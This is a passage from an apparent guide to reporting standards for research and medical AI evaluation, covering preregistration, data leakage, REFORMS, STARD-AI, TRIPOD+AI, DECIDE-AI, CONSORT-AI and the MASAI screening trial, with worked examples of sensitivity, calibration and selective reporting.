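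*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers, and found support in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true effect would have supported only about 80% of them. So the 96% can't be an honest record of everything psychologists tried. The 44% is harder to interpret, because researchers choose which projects to submit as Registered Reports and may pick their riskier ideas or findings they doubt.

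Neither remedy shows readers what another reasonable analysis would have found. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the tendency of original papers to report larger effects than reanalyses do, but to do little about how much results vary between analysts. A plan stops a researcher from picking the most convenient of the 32 analyses, but the one she registered isn't necessarily more correct than the others. Aczel and colleagues recommend giving the data to several analysts or running a *multiverse analysis*, in which one team runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results.

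### Reporting standards and data-sharing rules

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its Journal Article Reporting Standards in 2008 and expanded them in 2018. They do for psychology papers roughly what CONSORT does for trials, and several items concern analytic flexibility. Researchers report how they chose the sample size, defined outliers and handled missing data, and which hypotheses were primary, secondary or exploratory. Readers can then see the choices behind the reported analysis, but not the analyses the researchers tried and abandoned.

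The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, published in 2015, are written for journals instead of authors. The original version had eight standards, including ones for data, code, materials, preregistration and replication, and a journal could adopt each at one of three levels. For data, the lowest level requires an article to state whether the data are available. The middle level requires authors to deposit the data in a trusted repository, and at the top level someone other than the authors must also rerun the analysis before publication. The 2025 revision covers seven research practices, including the use of a reporting guideline. It adds two kinds of independent check, one for selective reporting of results and one for whether the data and code reproduce the published numbers. It also recognises four kinds of study that test earlier claims, including replications and multiverse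 analyses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes its transparency principle from this version.

The third *Nature* study suggests that journal rules on data sharing matter. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sought the data behind 600 papers and obtained them for 144 (24%). They attempted to repeat the original analyses for 143 papers, some with data rebuilt from the original sources. The numbers matched exactly for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, breaks the results down by journal policy. The team obtained data for 87.5% of papers in journals that required data sharing and 16% in journals that did not. Exact matches were also more common in journals with the rule (70.5% against 40.3%), but the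 team calls this evidence only suggestive. Most of the journals with rules were in economics and political science, where researchers may share more anyway.

The team at least approximately reproduced 88% of papers when it had both data and code, compared with 38% when it had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent of data and code would be the prompts, the model's raw answers and the scoring script.

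Journal policies seem to have less effect on the quality of plans. *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors* (Hahn, Glöckner and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of preregistrations specified all six procedural details it looked for. Completeness was not associated with a journal's TOP Factor, a score for how far its policies follow the TOP guidelines. This may be because an editor has to read a plan to judge it but can quickly check whether a data file exists.

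### Data leakage

Researchers who train predictive models can also fool themselves through *data leakage*. They measure a model's accuracy on test data it has not seen, which protects them against many bad choices, because a model that has merely memorised its training data will do badly. Leakage breaks that protection when information that would not be available in real use reaches the model during training, or when the test data are otherwise easier than the cases the claim concerns.

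In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 measurements of pure noise for each case, so that no model could beat a 50% error rate. They picked the 100 measurements that correlated best with the class across all 50 cases. They then cross-validated, repeatedly training a model on most of the cases and testing it on the rest, and got an average error of 3%. The error was this low because the test cases had already helped to choose the measurements.

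In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. They distinguished eight types, which fall into three families:

- **No clean separation between training and test data.** The researchers have no test set, or they fill in missing values or select inputs using all the data, or the same cases appear on both sides.
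- **Illegitimate inputs.** A model that predicts high blood pressure from a list including blood-pressure drugs has been told the answer.
- **A test set that does not match the claim.** A model that forecasts the future trains on data from after the test period, or one patient's X-rays appear in both sets, or the researchers have removed the difficult cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. This kind of error can happen without cheating, and preregistration would not have prevented it if the plan had specified the leaky procedure.

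### The REFORMS checklist

REFORMS is a checklist for studies that use machine learning to make scientific claims, with 32 items in eight groups. Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 colleagues from several disciplines published it in 2024.

| Group | Items | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population that the claim concerns, why they chose it, and why they used machine learning |
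| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The dataset, code, computing environment, instructions, and a script that regenerates the results |
| Data quality | 7 | Sources, sampling frame, suitability for the task, outcome variable, sample size, missing data, and how well the data represent the population |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Excluded cases, the treatment of impossible or corrupt values, and every transformation of the raw data |
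| Modelling | 6 | All the models they trained, why they chose those types, how they evaluated them, how they selected the ones they report, how they tuned them, and which baselines they used |
| Data leakage | 3 | How they kept test data out of preprocessing and training, how they handled duplicates and related cases, and why each input is legitimate |
| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | The metrics, the uncertainty around them, and the reasons for any statistical tests |
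| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Evidence that the findings hold elsewhere, and settings where the authors do not expect them to hold |

The study-goals items would require the company with the pneumonia model to say whether "matches doctors" refers to adults in one emergency department or to everyone with a cough. Its answers to the data-quality items would show that the X-rays were unusually clear, and its answers to the preprocessing items would show who removed the blurred ones. Under modelling, the company would have to disclose that it had trained ten variants and say how it chose among them. The baseline item is equally important, because a model can look impressive when compared with an untuned one.

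In several REFORMS items, authors are asked to justify a choice, which goes a little beyond reporting into conduct. Authors who don't know that their data leaked will fill in the leakage items incorrectly, and others can then find the mistake only by checking the shared code and data. The items are also written for researchers who trained the model themselves. Someone who tests a commercial chatbot usually can't say whether the test questions were in its training data, because the developer hasn't published that data.

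### Preregistering machine learning research

Machine learning researchers have also proposed borrowing preregistration. In 2020, a year before van Miltenburg and colleagues' proposal, a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tried something close to Registered Reports, in which reviewers judged proposals before the experiments were run. In 2023 Jake Hofman, Jessica Hullman and colleagues offered a short preregistration template for predictive modelling and studied how machine learning researchers responded to it. Hofman and colleagues were worried about researchers who make decisions after seeing the data or unintentionally reuse the test set.

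Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux set out the fullest case against preregistration in a 2023 dialogue in which they argued both sides. The objections were that it might push the field towards confirming hypotheses at the expense of exploring, make researchers less willing to take risks, and encourage people to register ideas merely to claim credit for them.

Engineers have a more basic objection, which is that much of their work is a search for something that works, and they often can't describe a system until they have tried 200 versions of it. A plan written at the start would describe a system nobody ended up building. They may not need a plan anyway, because one test of the winning version on fresh data gives an unbiased score, however chaotic the search was. Psychologists seldom have this protection because fresh participants are expensive.

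Supporters can accept all of this and still point out that the protection depends on testing only once. Most public benchmarks have published their test questions, so researchers can test as often as they like, and readers have to trust their account of how often they did. Papers also usually claim that a new method beats an old one, which is a hypothesis, and the result depends on how much effort went into tuning each method. A preregistered plan can fix the tuning budget for the old method before anyone knows the scores. Researchers need not register any earlier than that, and Claesen and colleagues regard preregistration as a way of separating exploratory from confirmatory results, without favouring either.

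The objection therefore applies much more to registering a system's development than to registering its final test. An organiser can do better than registering either by keeping the test questions secret and limiting the number of submissions, which enforces restrictions that researchers only promise to follow in a plan. But a hidden test set doesn't settle which prompt, metric or number of attempts the headline score should use. Evaluators have an advantage over psychologists here because rerunning a model is often cheap. They can often run all 60 combinations of prompt, metric and variant described earlier and publish the whole range of scores.

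## Reporting how accurate a medical AI model is and how it was first used

Before the company can run a randomised trial of its pneumonia model, it has to test the model on stored X-rays, where a mistake harms nobody, and then let a few doctors use it on real patients. TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI cover reports of tests on stored X-rays, and DECIDE-AI covers reports of early use on patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

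Suppose the model marks each X-ray as "pneumonia" or "clear", and a panel of specialists uses CT scans to determine the correct diagnoses. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* defines *sensitivity* as the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. *Specificity* is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative.

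A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray wants to know how likely it is that the patient has pneumonia. The *positive predictive value*, the proportion of flagged people who have the disease, gives this probability. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The table shows results for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Test set, half with pneumonia | Clinic, 2% with pneumonia |
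|---|---|---|
| People with pneumonia | 500 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 18 |
| People without pneumonia | 500 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

Nine in ten of the same model's flags are correct in the test set, but only about one in six are in the clinic, because a much larger share of the people there are healthy and more of the flags are false alarms. For about half its flags in the clinic to be correct, the model would need a specificity of about 98%.

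Researchers have good reason to build test sets in which half the patients have the disease, because at 2% prevalence they would have to collect about 25,000 X-rays to find 500 people with pneumonia. A balanced set can still give sound estimates of sensitivity and specificity. But if a company reported that "90% of flagged patients had pneumonia" without saying how it had assembled the test set, a hospital would expect alarms to be correct nearly six times as often as they would be. Under a new item in STARD-AI, authors report whether the disease is as common in their data as it is among the intended patients.

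*AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* reports following the core principles of STARD-AI. The study distinguishes two cancers, with 25 patients in each group, and its metrics include positive predictive value, which depends on how common each cancer is among the patients tested. One of the two, hepatocellular carcinoma, is much more common in practice. If only 15% of a clinic's patients had the rarer cancer, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity for it would be correct for about 61% of the patients it identified as having it, compared with 90% if the groups were equal. Readers can correct for this difference because the study gives the group sizes.

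Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between groups of patients. Pneumonia is easier to spot if all the patients with it came from intensive care and all the others were healthy volunteers. STARD therefore has items on how severe the disease was and which other conditions the patients without it had.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of ill patients tested than on the total. If the company tested 1,000 ordinary clinic patients and the model caught 18 of the 20 with pneumonia, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 97%. If the model caught 450 of 500 patients with pneumonia, the interval would run from about 87% to 92%.

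### Calibration

Many models give each patient a probability instead of a yes or no, so researchers need two further measures. *Discrimination* is how well the model separates people with the outcome from people without it. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the model's estimates match what happened. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease.

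A model can discriminate very well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the company trained its model on the half-and-half data, and the probabilities are accurate there. Among patients there with a score of 90%, nine have pneumonia for every one who doesn't. In the clinic, people without pneumonia outnumber people with it by 49 to 1. If the X-rays otherwise look alike in both places, the ratio among patients with that score drops from 9:1 to 9:49, so only 16% of them have pneumonia. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC is unchanged. A doctor who trusted the 90% would give antibiotics to many people who didn't need them.

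*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging medical prediction models mainly on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and warns that miscalibration leads to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment. It says calibration may matter less in *internal validation*, when researchers build and test a model on the same population. A good calibration plot from the hospital where a model was developed is therefore weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated at other hospitals.

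A model has *clinical utility* if using it leads to better decisions on average, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the 2% clinic, the model gives 18 correct flags and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients. If a doctor would accept treating nine people unnecessarily to treat one person with pneumonia, each false flag cancels out a ninth of a correct one. The *net benefit* is then 18 − 98/9, or about 7 correct flags. Treating nobody scores 0, and treating everybody scores 20 − 980/9, or about −89. If she would accept only three unnecessary treatments, the model scores 18 − 98/3, or about −15, and she would do better to treat nobody than to follow it. *Decision curve analysis* repeats this calculation over a range of trade-offs. A doctor without the model would usually do better than treating everybody or nobody, so a positive net benefit doesn't prove that the model improves her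 decisions.

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to specify every measure they used to evaluate performance, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. A team that never checked calibration can truthfully complete this item by listing only the AUC. Their paper could report an excellent AUC even if, at the reader's hospital, only 16% of patients given a 90% risk have the predicted outcome. Only a reader who knows to look for a calibration plot would notice that it is missing.

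### Choosing between TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI

*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* gives examples from dental imaging. STARD-AI suits a study of whether a model detects root fractures or cysts, and TRIPOD+AI suits a model that predicts how a lesion will behave or how treatment will turn out.

A study of the pneumonia model can fall under either guideline, and the choice can reasonably depend on what the paper claims. TRIPOD+AI fits better if the company presents a new model and explains how it built it, while STARD-AI fits better if an outside team counts the finished product's right and wrong flags. The case for TRIPOD+AI is stronger when doctors will see the probability itself, because STARD-AI seems to have no item on calibration.

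In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published a new prediction-model checklist to replace the 2015 version, which they say should no longer be used. The old checklist had 22 items with 37 subitems, according to *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, and the new one has 27 items with 52 subitems. Eight of the 52 subitems apply only to developing a model and four only to evaluating one, so a team that evaluates someone else's model has 44 to complete.

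The 2015 checklist mainly concerned regression models, which authors can usually print as an equation. A neural network with millions of parameters won't fit in a paper, so authors now say how others can obtain or run the model, for example through code or an online interface, and disclose any restrictions. Collins and colleagues also added:

- a section on open science, covering the protocol, registration, data and code
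- items on fairness throughout, including known health inequalities between groups
- a recommendation to report performance in key subgroups
- an item on involving patients and the public. It got 69% support in the survey, just under the 70% threshold, but the steering group put it to the final meeting anyway.

TRIPOD+AI avoids the word "validation" for testing a model's performance, because many machine learning researchers use "validation data" for the data on which they tune a model. It also rejects the phrase "validated model", since "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model that performs well in one hospital in 2023 may not perform well elsewhere or later. The guideline was announced in April 2019 and took five years to develop. It does not address large language models, which TRIPOD-LLM now covers.

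STARD-AI keeps the 30 items of STARD 2015 and extends them. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* argued that STARD-AI was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance, making the studies hard to judge or compare. The final checklist has 40 items, 14 of them new and four modified, and *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of commercial software for detecting AI-written text, paraphrases them all. Most of the new items concern the data and the people who labelled it, how the developers built the model, who will use it, and fairness. Vinay and colleagues warn that the checklist may put researchers off because it is long, and that it lacks detailed instructions for authors.

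### What authors report about an accuracy study

The column on STARD-AI follows the *AUDIT-AI* paraphrase.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Sources of the development and evaluation data, how representative they are, and when recruitment and follow-up began and ended | Whether the data came from routine care, a new collection or an open repository; where and when; which devices captured them |
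| Eligibility | Criteria for participants, number and location of centres, treatments received | Criteria for patients and for data, in the order applied; whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series |
| The right answer | Definition and timing of the outcome, and the assessors' qualifications if it takes judgement | The reference standard and the reasons for choosing it, who labelled the data, and whether assessors could see the model's results |
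| Sample size | How the team arrived at it and why it was sufficient, separately for development and evaluation | The intended size and how the team determined it |
| Missing data | How the team handled them, and reasons for omitting any | How the team handled missing data and indeterminate results |
| Performance | All measures and plots, with confidence intervals | A cross-tabulation of the model's results against the reference standard, and accuracy with confidence intervals |
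| Subgroups | Performance in key groups | Analysis of errors, algorithmic bias and fairness |
| Access | The model, data and analysis code, with any restrictions | Datasets and code, and whether the team stored the model's outputs for audit |

Missing data can greatly change a headline figure. Suppose the model can't read the X-rays of 50 of the 500 people with pneumonia, and it flags 405 of the other 450. If the company leaves out the unreadable X-rays, it can report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the model caught only 81% of the people who were ill. The unreadable X-rays may well come from the sickest patients, who can't stand up or hold their breath for the picture. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* examined 34 imaging studies and found that only seven reported how they had handled missing data and only 11 had tested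 their model on external data.

Averages can also hide a group for which the model works badly. A model that catches 376 of 400 ill people under 80 (94%) and 74 of 100 ill people over 80 (74%) has an overall sensitivity of 90%. Doctors on a geriatric ward would want the lower figure, but a company would have been less likely to report it under the 2015 version of TRIPOD.

Details about labelling matter because the reference standard may be wrong. If the "right answer" for each X-ray came from one radiologist's old report, and the company also trained the model on her reports, a high score might mean the model had learned to repeat her mistakes. Readers can suspect this only if the paper identifies who labelled each dataset.

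Outside evaluators can't always supply the information that reporting guidelines ask for. The *AUDIT-AI* team noted that the vendors of the software it was testing don't disclose how they developed it, so the team recorded the versions and kept them fixed. Stored outputs partly make up for such gaps, because another researcher can rescore them even if the vendor withdraws the product. Sharing code remains uncommon in some fields. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* reviewed 34 studies and found that five had made their code public and none reported following TRIPOD.

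Complete answers to every item would still leave the reader to decide whether the study was any good, for which PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-3 exist.

### DECIDE-AI and the first use on patients

A model that did well on stored X-rays may fail in a hospital for reasons that stored X-rays can't reveal. Its alert may arrive after the doctor has sent the patient home, or doctors may ignore the alert or trust it too much. The hospital's patients and scanners may also differ from those in the training data, which is called *dataset shift*. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) note in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that some models match experts in laboratory tests, but little high-quality evidence shows that they improve doctors' performance or patients' outcomes.

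Drug companies deal with a similar gap by running small phase 1 and phase 2 trials, mostly to check safety and find a dose, before a large phase 3 trial. Vasey and colleagues argue that AI systems need an equivalent stage, and they wrote the DECIDE-AI guideline for reporting it. It covers small studies in which the system's advice affects patients' care, unlike studies in *silent* or *shadow* mode, where the system runs on current patients without affecting their care. DECIDE-AI applies to any study design and is meant for systems that support doctors instead of replacing them. It has 17 AI-specific items, with 28 subitems, and ten general ones on matters such as funding and statistical methods.

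Many of the AI-specific items concern the doctors who use the system. After long discussion, the experts decided that users count as participants in the study, since an experienced user may get better results from the same software. Authors therefore report how they recruited users as well as patients, what training the users had and how often they used the system. If the six doctors in the pneumonia study had all helped to design the software, readers would learn little from the results about how a tired junior doctor would use it at night.

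Authors also report how often users agreed with the system, and when and why they overruled it. In the clinic from the prevalence example, where five flags in six are false, doctors may soon start dismissing flags without looking closely, including the correct ones. The model's sensitivity would still be 90%, but fewer patients would benefit.

*Human factors* is the study of how people interact with tools and systems. Under this heading, authors describe how they tested the software's usability and report *learning curves*, which plot users' performance against their experience. Suppose doctors take four minutes to check a flagged X-ray in their first week and one minute by their sixth. The study's average time would describe neither beginners nor experienced users. The curve would also help the company plan its randomised trial, since a trial that began on doctors' first day with the software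 would partly measure how well beginners cope.

The safety items require authors to explain how they defined and looked for significant errors, and to list the errors they found. For each error, authors must report the rate, the apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and the possible effect on patients. Errors may come from the model, the software around it, the hardware or the users. For example, a model may read an X-ray correctly, but the hospital's software may attach the result to the wrong patient's record, an error that an accuracy study would not detect.

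A comparison group is optional. Vasey and colleagues think these studies are usually too small to show whether a system works better than normal care, and other sources can often supply the information that a comparison would add. The experts left out whether users trust a system and whether they can understand its outputs, because nobody has an accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues admit that this shows how conservative consensus methods are, since only widely accepted ideas get enough votes. Some experts also worried that the list was too long for one article. The group replied that authors who haven't studied learning curves, for example, can say so and explain why. A team that studied very little can therefore still comply if it reports what it left out and why.

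### Changes made during the study

Changing the system during a large trial can make the result impossible to interpret. In early-stage studies, though, changing the system is often the purpose, because doctors find problems that the developers can fix. The experts were divided on whether to allow changes. The guideline permits them but requires authors to report each one, with its timing, the reason for it and any difference in outcomes afterwards.

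Suppose 3,000 patients come through the department in eight weeks, and 60 of them have pneumonia. In the first four weeks, the model flags 27 of the 30 people with pneumonia and gives 147 false alarms. The doctors complain, so the company raises the score at which the model flags an X-ray. In the last four weeks, it flags 21 of the other 30 and gives only 44 false alarms.

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | All eight weeks |
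|---|---|---|---|
| People with pneumonia | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) | 48 (80%) |
| False alarms | 147 | 44 | 191 |

A report that left out the change would give a sensitivity of 80%, which is wrong for both versions. A hospital that bought the current version would expect it to miss one case in five, but it had missed nearly one in three. With only 30 ill patients in each period, even the correct figures are rough, and the drop from 27 detected cases to 21 could be partly due to chance.

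By week five the doctors had a month's practice with the software and may have been handling its flags better, so even full reporting would not show how much of the improvement came from the new setting. To find out, the company would need to keep the setting fixed for a further period or test it in a randomised trial.

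## Reporting a randomised trial of an AI tool

After the first use on patients, the company can test its pneumonia model in a randomised trial, with deaths within 30 days as the primary outcome. SPIRIT-AI lists what the trial's protocol should include about the AI, and CONSORT-AI does the same for the final report. Authors complete them alongside the general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists 15 items for the protocol. Fourteen of them reappear in CONSORT-AI with little more than a change of tense. In the protocol, researchers name the software version they will use and describe how they plan to find errors. In the report, they name the version they used and describe the errors they found. Readers with both documents can spot changes they would miss with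 the report alone.

The 15th item, which appears only in SPIRIT-AI, requires researchers to describe any earlier evidence that the AI works, published or not, and to consider whether it came from similar patients, a similar setting and a similar use. If they have no such evidence, they must say so. An ethics committee needs this information before the trial, when it can still stop a company from trying an untested model on patients.

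### What the 14 items cover

The first few items concern what the AI is for. Authors identify the intervention as AI in the title or abstract, name the type of model and state its intended use. In the introduction they explain where the AI fits into patients' care and who uses it. These details matter in breast screening, where AI can do different jobs. In ScreenTrust MRI, a Swedish trial whose protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening* (2023), follows SPIRIT-AI, the AI selects women for an extra MRI scan. Elmore and Miglioretti (2025), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*, plan to test AI as an aid to finding cancers on ordinary mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In a third trial, MASAI, the AI also determines how many radiologists look at each mammogram. If all three teams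 reported only that "AI improved breast screening", a hospital could buy software for a job it had not been tested on.

CONSORT-AI has separate items for which patients could enter the trial and which data the AI would accept. An eligible patient's scan may still be too poor for the software to use. Authors report any minimum standard for data quality, who applied it and when. The timing matters because removing patients after randomisation can make a useless model look good. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are too ill to hold still for a clear X-ray. If 20% of those 100 die, compared with 5% of the rest, each group has 65 deaths (6.5%). If researchers then exclude the patients with unreadable X-rays from the AI group only, that group has 45 deaths among 900 patients (5%), and the model appears to have cut deaths by almost a quarter.

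Two more items cover how the researchers collected, selected and prepared the inputs, and what they did when an input was poor or missing. Without these details, a hospital may feed raw images to a model that did well on cleaned ones. Liu and colleagues ask for the same information about the control group, since a blurred scan is also harder for a radiologist to read. The item on poor inputs overlaps with the one about what data the AI would accept, so authors may reasonably answer both in one passage.

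Authors also describe how they fitted the AI into each hospital, including any special equipment and any retraining on local data. If every hospital in a trial retrained the model, then the researchers tested several models. A new hospital would probably have to retrain the model on its own data to get the same result.

Trial authors often leave out the AI tool's version, though stating it takes only a few words. They are also supposed to report whether earlier studies used the same version and whether the version changed during the trial. A trial can take years, and by the time it ends the company may be selling a quite different product under the same name. Without version numbers, a hospital can't tell whether the trial's result applies to the product on offer.

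People often handle an AI tool's inputs. In some trials of software that finds polyps, the doctor chooses which video clips the software analyses. A skilled doctor may choose clips in which the polyp is already obvious, and the software gets credit for her skill. Authors therefore report any human role in handling the inputs, and the skill and training it required. When something goes wrong, these details also help readers work out whether the user departed from the procedure or the software failed.

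Authors then specify the AI's output and how it affected decisions. In Liu and colleagues' example, software estimates the probability that a lesion is skin cancer, and the report should state the probability at which doctors remove it, such as 80%. A clinic that used 50% instead would operate on more people, and the trial would not show whether the additional patients benefited. If doctors departed from the protocol in how they used the output, authors report that too.

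Under the item on errors, researchers should report the results of any analysis of *performance errors*, cases in which the AI fails to perform as expected, and how they identified those errors. If they did no such analysis, they must explain why. A model might miss pneumonia in nearly everyone with a pacemaker and still do well on average. Without this analysis, a heart ward that bought the model would discover the problem on its own patients.

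Finally, authors state whether and how others can access the AI or its code, and on what terms. A company can comply by stating that nobody else may have access to either, so outsiders know that they can't check the result themselves.

### Using the items with CONSORT 2025

CONSORT-AI still uses the 2010 numbering, so authors have to match its items to the 2025 checklist themselves. SPIRIT-AI has the same problem because it follows the 2013 protocol checklist, which the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) has updated. No new version of either AI extension seems to have appeared or been announced by October 2026. The team that revised CONSORT took suggestions from the lead authors of the extensions on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, but Hopewell and colleagues do not list the AI extension among these.

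Most of the AI items can simply move to the matching line of the new checklist, published by CONSORT (2025), but a few need more thought:

- **Access to the AI.** Liu and colleagues put this under funding, which is now item 5a. The new item 4, on access to data, code and other materials, is a better place for it.
- **Users' skills.** The new item 12b covers eligibility criteria for the people who deliver a treatment, such as surgeons. The doctors who use an AI tool fit there.
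- **Use in practice.** The new item 24a covers how the researchers actually delivered the treatment, so authors can report there that doctors ignored the AI's advice.
- **Errors.** Authors can explain how they defined and looked for errors under item 15, on assessing harms, and give the results under item 27.

The simplest procedure is to complete the CONSORT 2025 checklist as the main form and attach the CONSORT-AI checklist with its original item numbers. Authors enter page numbers in both, so a reviewer can use either one to find an item in the paper.

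### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need a second reader.

After a radiographer took the images, a computer assigned each woman at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more.

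The primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, which they judged acceptable given the work that AI might save.

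Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026) that the trial assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

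The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI method could therefore plausibly produce anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is within the 20% margin, the trial narrowly succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

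The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The sensitivities then imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So screening found roughly 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may otherwise have surfaced after the two years. Others might never have harmed the women, and treating them would be a drawback of the method, even though finding them raises its sensitivity. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about the additional *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

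The registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), first appeared three days before the trial began. It gives the same primary outcome and margin as the report, but a slightly different age range. The entry lists ages 40 to 74, whereas Lång and colleagues included women up to 80 because, as their paper makes clear, Sweden continues to screen women with a history of breast cancer.

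The next table marks the CONSORT-AI items against Lång and colleagues' report, which describes the software and the reading procedure in detail.

| CONSORT-AI item | CONSORT 2025 item | What Lång and colleagues reported | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i) AI and type of model in title or abstract | 1a, 1b | AI in the title; "deep learning" only in the methods | Partly |
| 1a,b (ii) Intended use in title or abstract | 1a, 1b | Choosing one or two readers, and marking suspicious areas | Yes |
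| 2a (i) Place in care and users | 6 | Support for radiologists in a national screening programme | Yes |
| 4a (i) Criteria for participants | 12a | All women eligible for screening, with no exclusions | Yes |
| 4a (ii) Criteria for input data | 12a | A complete examination for the analysis, but no minimum image quality for the AI | Partly |
| 4b Fitting the AI into the setting | 11 | The mammography machine, image archive and separate worklists | Yes |
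| 5 (i) Version | 13 | Transpara 1.7.0 | Yes |
| 5 (ii) Acquiring inputs | 13 | One make of machine, two views of each breast, extra views for implants | Yes |
| 5 (iii) Poor or missing inputs | 13 | Repeat images where needed; standard reading if the AI failed to process an examination | Yes |
| 5 (iv) Human role in handling inputs | 12b, 13 | Radiographers took the images; nothing on their training or on any human step before the AI's analysis | Partly |
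| 5 (v) Output | 13 | Risk scores and marks, with the thresholds for showing them | Yes |
| 5 (vi) Effect on decisions | 13, 24a | Rules for one or two readers, the order of reading, and when to recall a woman for more tests | Yes |
| 19 Performance errors | 15, 27 | Cancers found at each risk score, but no definition of an error or study of its causes | Partly |
| 25 Access | 4 | The software's maker, but nothing on terms of access to the software or code | No |

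The trial report meets most of the items and includes some useful details. The AI gave no score to 306 women, but the researchers kept them in the AI group for the analysis, which avoids the bias in the pneumonia example. Lång and colleagues also reported the radiologists' experience. Only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read a mammogram alone, so a clinic that relies on beginners can't assume it would get the same results.

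A trial report can meet a guideline item and still leave an important question open. The researchers told radiologists to recall the women in the highest 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. The software flagged 490 examinations, but radiologists recalled only 189 of these women. They may have judged the other 301 to be obvious false alarms or ignored the instruction. If they had recalled all 490, total recalls would have risen by about a third, from 861 to 1,162. A hospital that followed the instruction more literally could therefore worry many more healthy women than the trial did.

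The gap in error reporting matters too. Of the 244 cancers that screening found in the AI group, the software had given 36 a score below 10, including six with scores of 7 or less. Radiologists caught them, but a description of what these cancers looked like would help other radiologists know when to distrust a low score.

A hospital can presumably buy the software because it is a commercial product, but researchers who want to test it independently aren't told on what terms they could. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated versions of the software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This would help with the problem of outdated versions, although it can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores.

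### Performance errors in chatbots and digital therapies

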